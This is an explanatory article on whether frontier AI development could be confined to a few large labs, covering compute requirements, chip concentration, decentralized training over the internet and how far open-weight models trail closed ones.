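# Could AI development be restricted to a few large labs?

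## What is the argument that AI cannot be confined to a few labs?

A few companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable artificial intelligence models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some researchers and policymakers expect future models to be dangerous, so they want governments to keep the most powerful AI in a few hands, or to limit even the frontier labs. A common reply is that this cannot work because anyone can buy or rent chips, researchers publish their methods, and investors keep funding newcomers. A government that wanted to stop dangerous AI would therefore have to watch small groups of competent programmers as well as the big companies.

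People who agree on little else make this argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects AI much smarter than people to kill everyone by default. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he wrote that humanity can't just decide not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) because "GPUs are everywhere, and knowledge of algorithms is constantly being improved and published". GPUs are the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too, and that weaker and weaker ones would follow.

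The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that planning around superintelligence is a mistake and that AI will spread through society much as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they use "nonproliferation", a term from nuclear arms control, for any policy that limits who can get powerful AI, and they call such policies infeasible to enforce. They argue that the knowledge is already widespread, that states and rich organizations can afford the training, and that the barrier drops every year, so keeping a restriction effective "would require increasingly draconian measures". Yudkowsky sees the spread of capability as setting a deadline for learning to make AI safe, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on making society harder to hurt.

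In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Hardware good enough to build dangerous AI is widely available, to buy or to rent.
2. The methods are public.
3. Money is available to people who want to try.
4. So a small team could build dangerous AI, if not now then before long.
5. A restriction fails if even one capable developer escapes it.
6. So a restriction has to police everyone who might be capable, small teams included.
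7. No government or group of governments can do that, at least at a price that a free society would pay.

The first three premises are factual and can be checked. Premise 4 is a forecast, and it doesn't follow from the first three without numbers, because hardware can be "widely available" to gamers and still be far too scarce for the job. Premise 7 combines a factual claim about what states can do with a judgment about what they should be willing to do.

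Premise 5, unlike the others, defines success. How reasonable it is depends on which harm the restriction is meant to prevent. If a single bad model anywhere would kill everyone, one escape is total failure and the premise is true. If the worry is that criminals will use AI for hacking or fraud, a rule that leaves ten groups with the capability instead of ten thousand has achieved much of its purpose.

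Not everyone who makes the argument needs every step. Yudkowsky allows an exception: the deadline would be delayed if all the powerful actors held back together, and removed if progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. He is therefore claiming that confinement would require enormous sacrifices, which is weaker than claiming it is impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor don't need premise 5, because they argue that a restriction gains little, does a lot of harm, and leaves society vulnerable when it fails.

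### What it takes to make a model

Premise 4 turns on quantities, and these need some vocabulary.

A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training finds the weights by processing a huge amount of text and other data and adjusting the numbers a little at a time to improve the model's outputs. Running the finished model is called inference. Developers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications, and chips in FLOP per second. "Compute" refers loosely to both, and a compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which some rule applies.

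Nvidia's H100 is a data center chip that performs on the order of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. The blogger Scott Alexander puts its price at $40,000 in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Analysts measure mixed stocks of chips in "H100-equivalents". Ten thousand H100s running for a hundred days at 40 percent of their top speed perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A single H100 running at the same speed would need about 2,700 years to do this.

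Running a trained model, called inference, takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on whether governments could still restrain AI if they wanted to, notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but can run on a cluster of only a few. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download its weights, so a small team can run a model it could never have trained. The weights of the largest open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. The team can also alter the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the compute for this at typically less than 1 percent of that used in the original training. Premise 1 is therefore fairly safe if it refers to hardware for running a strong model,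 but much more doubtful if it refers to hardware for making one.

The compute needed for a given capability also falls as methods improve, which is called algorithmic progress. The estimates that Barnett collects range from 3-fold to 60-fold per year. Suppose that some capability takes 100,000 GPUs today, and that the number needed falls at a steady rate while everything else stays the same. At 3-fold per year, it takes about ten and a half years to get down to one GPU (the logarithm of 100,000 divided by the logarithm of 3). At 60-fold, it takes less than three. Neither figure is a forecast, because nobody has shown that the trend continues down to a single chip, and a data-center GPU differs from a gaming card. But if two well-informed people assume different rates, they can agree about today's hardware and still disagree about premise 4.

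There is some direct evidence that capable models are getting smaller. *Small models, big threats* (2026) analyzed more than 5,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and found that the model size needed for competitive benchmark scores had fallen by as much as a factor of ten in a year. But size mostly determines what it takes to run a model. Developers often make small models by distillation, training them on the outputs of bigger ones, so a good small model is weak evidence that a small team could have built it without a large lab first building a bigger one.

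### Where the argument comes from

An early version of the argument is Yudkowsky's joke "Moore's Law for Mad Science", which plays on Gordon Moore's prediction about the growing number of transistors on a chip. In the wording that Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* reproduces, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Yudkowsky (2008) included the remark in a chapter on AI for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The serious claim is that destroying the world only gets easier over time. The rate is invented, and IQ is an odd thing to measure because a clever person also needs materials. A reader on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog pointed out in 2015 that the internet might supply enough information for a nuclear bomb, but not the plutonium. Much of the present dispute is over whether AI also depends on something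 that is hard to get.

Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, gave the argument a more careful form. The title echoes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that some invention might let almost anyone cause devastation. Bergal described a class of scenarios in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build the safe kind, and listed what would make them likely:

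- safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI;
- software holds progress back more than compute does;
- the compute available to individuals grows quickly, and unsafe AGI is the more straightforward extension of existing techniques;
- organizations can't keep software secret for long.

The intuition came from machine learning at the time, when large organizations made most of the progress and smaller teams soon reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. Bergal raised this as a worry to investigate, and asked whether investment in security and secrecy could make it less likely. The condition about software now looks doubtful for frontier training, which takes tens of thousands of chips, but the condition about secrecy has no such obvious counterexample.

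Later versions of the argument are more pessimistic about control. *Is it possible to prevent AGI?*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that if the hardware for AGI is already everywhere, only knowledge is left to restrict, and knowledge is harder to restrict than hardware. Its author thinks that stopping AGI is close to impossible, and that stopping superintelligence in the near term would be the hardest thing humans have ever done.

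Kapoor and Narayanan also make the newest academic version of this argument, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They grant that nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. In their view, AI has no equivalent bottleneck. The core techniques are well known, and adversaries, especially states, can match frontier models within months.

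### The case that chips are the bottleneck

Barnett disagrees. A small number of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips. Those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers. Alexander makes the same case in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which defends a proposed agreement for the United States and China to inspect each other's AI data centers. The plan's designers estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. If that is right, premise 6 is wrong for now, because governments would have to police chip factories and data centers but could leave nearly everyone else alone. Alexander compares this to the rules for Xanax, a prescription sedative. Its makers and sellers register and submit to inspection, and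 he points out that nobody calls this a police state.

Neither Barnett nor Alexander thinks the bottleneck will last by itself. Barnett says that controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and that holding AI back for more than a few months would probably also require some restrictions on research. Alexander concedes that once academic-grade hardware can train dangerous AI, an agreement between rivals who don't trust each other becomes impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Their disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore largely about when the bottleneck will end, and whether anyone could slow research and chip development enough to delay that.

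Kapoor and Narayanan regard export controls on chips as a modest measure that does little to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, because open-weight models and paid online access put the public at most a few months behind the frontier. The comparison of chips to uranium is fair for making a model but poor for copying one that somebody else has made.

### Which developers, and to what end

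The developers outside "a few labs" vary widely. Small teams have a few to a few dozen people and work with consumer hardware or a modest budget for renting it. Some start-ups have raised a billion dollars. Follower labs such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have large staffs and plenty of chips, and trail the frontier by some months.

The aims of restriction also differ. One is to keep others off the frontier, wherever it is. Another is to keep everyone, including frontier labs, below a fixed level of capability. A third is to buy time. The table gives a rough judgment of how strong the argument against restriction is for each aim.

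| | Keeping others off the frontier | Keeping everyone below a fixed level | Buying time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small team | Weak: frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips | Weak today, stronger every year | Weak: small teams probably get there last |
| Funded start-up | Strong if chips are on open sale, weaker if sellers must vet buyers | The same, and costs fall within its reach sooner than a small team's | Moderate: depends on control of chip sales and rentals |
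| Follower lab | Strong: it is close behind, often under another government | Strong unless its own government joins in | Strong if it stays outside the rules, since the gain is then only its lag |

The best evidence for the argument concerns follower labs, but the conclusion that everyone must be policed depends on what small teams can do. Restraining a follower lab such as Alibaba requires an agreement with China, not inspections of everyone who owns a GPU. That agreement may be as hard to achieve as policing everyone, but for diplomatic reasons. However, a follower lab that releases its weights gives every small team a model that none of them could have trained. Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, so his proposed rules concentrate on preventing the training.

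Small teams matter most when the aim is to keep AI below a fixed level of capability. A small team can improve every year and still be far behind the frontier, because the frontier also moves. But the cost of reaching a fixed level falls over time, so premise 4 eventually comes true unless chips and methods both stop improving. A government that only wants its companies to stay ahead can accept this, but one that believes a certain level of AI would be fatal can't.

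Premise 5 sets too high a standard if the aim is to delay superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes the plan that Alexander defends, in which the United States and China put off superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A developer who evaded the rules in 2041 would not have defeated that plan. Whether a ten-year delay would be worthwhile is a separate question, but its length depends on who first reaches the dangerous level outside the rules. If an unrestrained follower lab does, the delay is a matter of months. For a small team, the crude arithmetic above gives a range from about three years to more than ten.

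## How much can be trained on computers outside the big data centers?

The argument against confining AI development to a few labs starts with hardware that anyone can buy or rent. There is a lot of it, but a few companies own most of it. Epoch AI, a research group that measures the inputs to AI development, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. The figure is rough because Epoch AI bases it on company disclosures and analysts' estimates, excludes chips smuggled into China, and labels a significant minority of the total "Other".

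The owners aren't always the users. Cloud companies rent out much of what they own, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to companies with enormous fleets, but those companies also need chips for advertising, search or cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates of what five labs used in December 2025, for research, training and inference together:

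| Lab | H100-equivalents in use | 90 percent range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These add up to about 6.1 million. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five labs used 38 percent of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were running and the labs used about half. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably used less than half.

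The rest is already in use. Epoch AI guesses that it goes to lower-ranked developers, companies running open-weight models, and other kinds of AI such as video generation, robotics, biology and the systems that choose what people see on social media. Someone who wants to rent a large block of chips has to outbid these users, and increasingly the frontier labs too. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's grew about threefold. If two labs that together had 20 percent of the total kept growing that much faster than the world, Epoch AI calculates, they would have 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent in five. When Epoch AI wrote this in May 2026, rental prices had already risen by about 30 percent that year. Anthropic had just agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for one xAI data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another.

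Still, OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier by renting, so the route is open to anyone with enough money. A training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, roughly what xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025, would need about 145,000 H100s, less than 1 percent of the 16 million, running at 40 percent of top speed for a hundred days. That is some 350 million chip-hours, so each dollar of the hourly price per chip adds $350 million to the bill. A well-funded start-up could conceivably pay that, but a small team could not. Because ownership is so concentrated, a customer that large would most likely be renting from one of a handful of very large companies.

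### What one gaming card can train

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top-end gaming card from 2025, has a peak speed of about 2.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second at the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real training never reaches the peak, so this estimate assumes 40 percent of it, or 8.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per second. Dividing a model's training compute by that rate gives the time one card would need to train it.

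| Model | Training compute | Time on one RTX 5090 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | 9 months |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 120 years |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 190,000 years |

Forty percent of peak speed is reasonable for a card working alone but generous for cards working together over the internet. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that used about 105 graphics cards at a time, many of them RTX 5090s. The cards performed 3.08 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 40 days, or 8.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> per second for each card. That is about 40 percent of an RTX 5090's peak speed, but the pool also contained professional cards, and its average card was nearly twice as fast on paper as an RTX 5090, so the cards ran at only about 20 percent of their peak.

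The table also leaves out memory. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, whereas GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and training needs several times more for its intermediate results. One card therefore couldn't train GPT-3 in the ordinary way, even over the 120 years the arithmetic would take. A small team would use more than one card. Fifty could do GPT-3's arithmetic in a little over two years and Grok 4's in about 3,800 years. Renting a hundred H100s for a hundred days would also provide about as much compute as GPT-3 took.

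So a small team today has roughly the computing power of the frontier in 2020, and better methods let it do much more with that power than OpenAI could then. The slowest of the estimates that Barnett collected is a threefold gain in efficiency per year. At that rate, six years of algorithmic progress would cut the compute needed to match GPT-3's abilities by a factor of about 700, and the training time on one card from 120 years to two months. The frontier labs benefit from the same progress, so it doesn't help the team catch up with them.

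### Why running a model takes so much less

Training a model takes more computation than running it, mostly because of repetition. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Producing one token takes about two operations for every weight the model uses. Training on one token takes about six, because the computer also has to work backward through the model to find out how each weight should change. It repeats this for every token in a training set of trillions.

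Meta's Llama 3 405B is a good example because Meta published the details. The model has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Meta used 16,384 H100s and had an unexpected interruption about every three hours, according to its own account, cited by Avraham and colleagues. Writing a thousand-word answer with the finished model takes about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, which a single H100 at full speed can do in about one second. Memory is the harder requirement. At 8 bits each, the weights take up 405 gigabytes, which fits on a server with eight H100s and 640 gigabytes of memory. Training the model therefore took about 2,000 times as many chips as running it does.

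This remains mostly true as models get larger. In August 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max's 2.4 trillion weights, of which the model uses about 95 billion for each token. NVIDIA's *GB300 NVL72* page has a guide to running the model on a single 72-GPU rack and describes the model's capabilities as near the frontier. A start-up can easily afford to rent one rack, and smaller, less capable open models fit on a gaming graphics card.

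Running a model for many people at once takes far more hardware than running a few copies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI devoted about half of its compute in 2025 to inference, for around one billion users. A small team can therefore run a few copies of a strong model but not a million. How much protection this limit gives depends on the danger. A criminal who needs one expert assistant already has enough hardware, but someone who wanted a city-sized workforce of AI researchers would need a large data center to run it, even if they had the model's weights.

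### How training over the internet works

One gaming card would take far too long to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's, but about 690,000 RTX 5090s could do it in a hundred days if they worked as well together as they do alone. Decentralized training is an attempt to combine computers in this way, by connecting many separate ones over the internet to train one model.

The main obstacle is bandwidth. In ordinary large-scale training, each machine holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. It then calculates how each weight should change, and this set of numbers is called the gradient. The machines average their gradients and apply the same update before starting the next batch. Chips in one server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, so the averaging is quick. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, which is less than one ten-thousandth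 as fast.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates what this would mean for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. At 32 bits per weight, sending one gradient and receiving the average would take about eight days. Training involved around 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years.

Engineers have found two main ways to shrink that number, and they use both at once. One is to synchronize less often. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the standard method, DiLoCo, in 2023:

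1. Every machine starts from the same weights.
2. Each one trains alone on its own data for many steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each one compares its new weights with the ones it started from. The difference is its contribution.
4. The machines average their contributions, apply the result to the shared weights, and begin again.

DiLoCo let machines work independently for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality. This alone would cut the 5,000 years to about ten.

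The other way is to send smaller updates. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, shrank them particularly aggressively when training a model with 72 billion weights. They divided most of the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest changes from each block. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block, so a block took 64 × 14 = 896 bits. At full precision, it would have taken 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits, or 146 times as many. Each machine adds the changes it leaves out, slightly reduced, to its next update, so a small change that keeps recurring eventually grows large enough to send.

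The machines synchronized once every 30 steps, which brought the total reduction in communication to more than 4,000-fold compared with ordinary training. They computed for 20 minutes, then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds at internet speeds some households have, so communication took up less than 6 percent of the time.

A third technique reduces the memory each participant needs. Both methods above require each participant to hold the entire model, which rules out gaming cards for anything large. Avraham and colleagues, at the start-up Pluralis Research, instead cut the model into seven consecutive stages and gave each card one. A batch of text passes from card to card through the stages and then back again. Each card has to send its intermediate results to the next, which adds traffic, so the team compressed those results about a hundredfold.

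Even with faster connections, machines that train separately would produce a slightly worse model than machines kept in step, because their versions of the model diverge before being averaged. The loss grows with the number of nodes, or participants in the network, which can be anything from home computers to data centers. Epoch AI, drawing on experiments by other researchers, reports that going from one node to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If every further eightfold increase caused the same proportional loss, 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much compute as a single data center for the same result. The experiments stopped far short of 10,000 nodes, so the true penalty could be smaller or much larger.

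### The largest runs so far

INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect trained in 2024, was the first well-known sizable model from this work. It has 10 billion weights, was trained on one trillion tokens, and took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP on up to 112 H100s in 14 places. The machines synchronized every 100 steps and spent roughly 18 percent of their time waiting for each other.

Covenant-72B followed in March 2026. About 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips, trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, the training took about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 and a thousandth as much as Grok 4. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval, and at least 70 participants did during the run. A program checked whether each contribution improved the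 model and rewarded the useful ones through Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network.

Lidin and colleagues tested both models against three trained in ordinary data centers. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25 percent. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the sentence that sensibly comes next. Scores are percentages, and all the compute figures except INTELLECT-1's come from the same six-operations rule.

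| Model | Trained | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 (10B) | over the internet | 0.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | in a data center | 0.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 41.7 | 45.1 | 76.2 |
| Covenant-72B | over the internet | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| LLM360 K2 (65B) | in a data center | 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
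| Llama 2 70B | in a data center | 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

INTELLECT-1 did worse than a data-center model trained with only slightly more compute. Covenant-72B did about as well as its nearest equivalents, so the compression evidently didn't ruin it. But this doesn't show that training over the internet is now as efficient as training in a data center, because Covenant-72B benefited from better training data that researchers had put together since Llama 2 came out in 2023. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't control for differences in data and method.

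Matching Llama 2 is also a modest achievement by current standards. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called Covenant-72B a standard language model that people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024, though "a bit old fashioned in 2026" (Clark, 2026, *ImportAI 449*). A server with eight B200s costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so Covenant-72B is evidence about what a scattered group of small data-center operators can do together, rather than what hobbyists can do.

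The best evidence about home hardware is Pluralis-8B, a model that Avraham and colleagues trained in May and June 2026. Of the 330 machines that contributed, 55 percent had an RTX 4090 or 5090, and the rest had professional cards of a similar class. Machines joined 669 times and dropped out 607 times, but the run continued. It processed 63 percent as much text per unit of computing power as a conventional H100 cluster would have. But the model has only 8.6 billion weights, and training it took 3.08 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, about a 16,000th of what Grok 4 took. The run also depended on its organizers, because Pluralis's own machines handled the model's first and last stages throughout and a central service decided who could join.

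Not every attempt has produced a useful model. Nous Research, another start-up, trained a 40-billion-weight model called Consilience on about as many tokens as Covenant-72B. Consilience scored 24.2 percent on MMLU in Lidin and colleagues' tests, no better than guessing. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, the company called the run a successful test of training over the internet and said it was moving "from provability to performance" with several new models.

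No larger training run over the internet seems to have finished since Covenant-72B. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that in April 2026 there was a plan to train a model with a trillion weights on the same part of the Bittensor network. By then the team behind Covenant-72B had left. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports that the team's founder accused a co-founder of Bittensor of trying to regain control over the project. The successor project has so far published a model with 10 billion weights, which dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* page describes as the product of an open competition to improve it. Victor's *Bittensor This Week* reports a demonstration in which another group trained a 176-billion-weight model across four internet-connected nodes. This shows that a model of that size can be split up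 and trained this way, but it wasn't a completed training run.

Larger training runs count as "decentralized" if the word includes big companies linking their own data centers. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-weight model on about 3,000 GPUs in two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, at over 96 percent of the speed of a single site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examines whether companies could get enough electricity by doing this on a far larger scale. These projects are weak evidence of what small teams could do, because they need large data centers and fast dedicated links between them.

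### Could internet training catch up?

In December 2025 Epoch AI reviewed more than 100 papers on decentralized training and concluded that bandwidth wouldn't be the limit for some time. Developers hadn't yet combined all the known techniques, and doing so looked likely to allow far larger runs. It was less clear whether anyone could gather enough chips. The largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest models, but their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest models. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five years. Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half years, or the middle of 2031.

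To judge how long such growth could last, Epoch AI looked at two older networks, Folding@home and Bitcoin. Folding@home volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, the project reached 2.43 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. A hundred days at that speed would give about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Bitcoin's participants own about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI hardware would pay for a data center capable of a training run of 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, well above the compute used to train Grok 4.

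Folding@home relied on goodwill, while Bitcoin pays its participants. Bitcoin's specialized machines can't train a language model, so it only shows how much people will invest when a network pays well. Covenant-72B also paid participants but had trouble getting enough of them. An average of 17 out of a possible 20 contributed to each update, and the team had to change its training schedule because turnout was lower than planned. Pluralis attracted more owners of smaller machines than it had room for. It capped outside participation at about 60 machines at a time, and 404 of the 612 computers people offered never got in. Even if all 612 had joined and each had matched the run's average speed per machine, they would have needed about a hundred days to perform as much computation as Covenant-72B took.

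Epoch AI concluded that growth could continue for another three to six years but that decentralized projects were unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. Even if they did, efficiency losses would leave their models behind. The past year fits the more cautious part of that forecast. If growth had continued at 20-fold a year, someone should have finished a run about nine times the size of Covenant-72B by December 2026, but apparently nobody has. However, runs this large are rare, and a single success could bring growth back to the trend.

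The companies with the most chips have little reason to train models over the internet. Epoch AI expects frontier labs to keep building data centers, which are more efficient, and to leave internet training to smaller companies. Some smaller companies have also moved to data centers. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, which is later and larger than INTELLECT-1, in a centralized setting.

Outsiders who want to train a big model can also borrow a cluster. Marin, an open research project, began training a model with 535 billion weights in September 2026 on computing power donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a plan to train on 18 trillion tokens, using 23 billion of the weights for each. That works out at about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, five times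 as much as Covenant-72B but only a 200th as much as Grok 4. Simpson's *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (2026) describes work on a model with about a trillion weights on shared public computers in the European Union. Both projects needed the agreement of somebody with a large cluster.

The number of people involved in training a model may be falling faster than the number of chips. DoNews' *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), a Chinese trade press article, reports the start-up Mirendil's claim that one researcher directing AI agents built a coding model with between 100 and 500 billion weights in three and a half months. The agents wrote more than 99 percent of the code. Mirendil puts the cost at under $10 million, including the agents, data processing and research experiments. In the company's own test of how well models predict unfamiliar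 code, its model came second to Moonshot's Kimi K3 and ahead of models from DeepSeek and Nvidia. If these claims are accurate, a tiny team can produce a serious specialized model, but it needs a budget that most tiny teams don't have.

After the initial training, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, which is easier to spread across scattered computers. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the weights shift toward whatever worked. Most of the compute goes into generating attempts, which is inference. Computers in different places can do this with a slightly outdated copy of the model and send back only the text. Epoch AI reports that Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 nodes this way for INTELLECT-2, and that the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. The project started from QwQ-32B,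 an open-weight model that Alibaba had already trained.

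## How soon do the leading labs' capabilities reach everyone else?

Like Prime Intellect, most people who want a strong model on their own hardware start from weights that a larger developer has released. How capable a model they can run depends less on their chips than on how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which developers keep private and rent out online.

Researchers usually measure this lag by taking an open model's score and looking up when a closed model first reached it. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a similar index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, instead measures how long open models took to match a few landmark closed ones.

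| What the open models had to match | When | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's index, average over all days | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| The same index, stricter rule for a match | January–May 2026 | 6 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | mid-2026 | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | mid-2026 | 8–10 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 (Cloutier and colleagues) | first half of 2026 | 4.8 and 6 months |
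| Artificial Analysis's index, best open model (Raschka) | December 3, 2026 | 3 months |
| The same index, best American open model | December 3, 2026 | 6 months |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because of when it is measured. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3, Raschka put the lag at 93 days, though neither model had changed. The lag is shortest on the day of a release and grows by one day every day until the next release. Epoch AI averages over all of those days, so its figure is longer than one taken on a release day.

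Epoch AI also uses a lenient test for whether an open model matches a closed one. Because benchmark scores are noisy, it recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the scores, and counts the open model as a match if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of them. If the open model's actual index score must be higher, the lag increases from four months to six.

The choice of tests matters more. A developer can prepare a model for a public benchmark, either by accident, when the questions end up in the training data, or on purpose, by building similar practice tasks. This is much harder with a private benchmark because the questions are secret. The two middle rows of the table come from the same method applied to 17 benchmarks, which measures the time between a closed model first passing some score and an open model doing so. Open models were almost twice as far behind on the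 private benchmarks as on the public ones.

Artificial Analysis found the same thing when it rebuilt its main index in October 2026 so that tests with private questions or answers made up 60 percent of it. The best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. The new version also had different and harder tasks, so secrecy may not explain the whole increase. Private tests can be unfair to open models, because testers often protect their questions by running these models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty setup can make a model perform a little worse than it should.

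It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues split the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and timed how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. They conclude that this time halves with each era. The second era began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, which an updated DeepSeek R1 matched after 8.5 months. The third began with Claude Opus 4.5, which Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 matched after 4.8 months. Three cases picked in hindsight are weak evidence for a trend. Also, by the time an open model matched the first model of an era, the frontier labs had released better ones.

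Other evidence points to a steady or slightly growing lag. On Epoch AI's index, the lag averaged three months from 2023 to October 2025 and four in early 2026. On the 17 benchmarks, it was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and grew afterward. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) thought in February that the gap was holding steady at about six months and would most likely be six to nine months in the future. Lambert works on open models and is one of their keenest advocates, so this estimate is unlikely to reflect a bias against them. SemiAnalysis's staff still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 may beat it on the firm's benchmarks, and this preference also fits the longer estimates.

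All these lags start from the day a closed model goes on sale, but its developer has it before then. SemiAnalysis counts 218 days between OpenAI finishing GPT-4's training and releasing it. The time between a lab first having a capability and the public being able to download it is therefore longer than the table shows, perhaps by several months. Followers also hold models back, but for less time. Artificial Analysis had already tested Kimi K3.1 Pro about a week before Moonshot published the weights.

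### Who makes the open models

Large developers (Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Meta and Amazon) made the open models that set these records, so this evidence doesn't show that small teams are only a few months behind.

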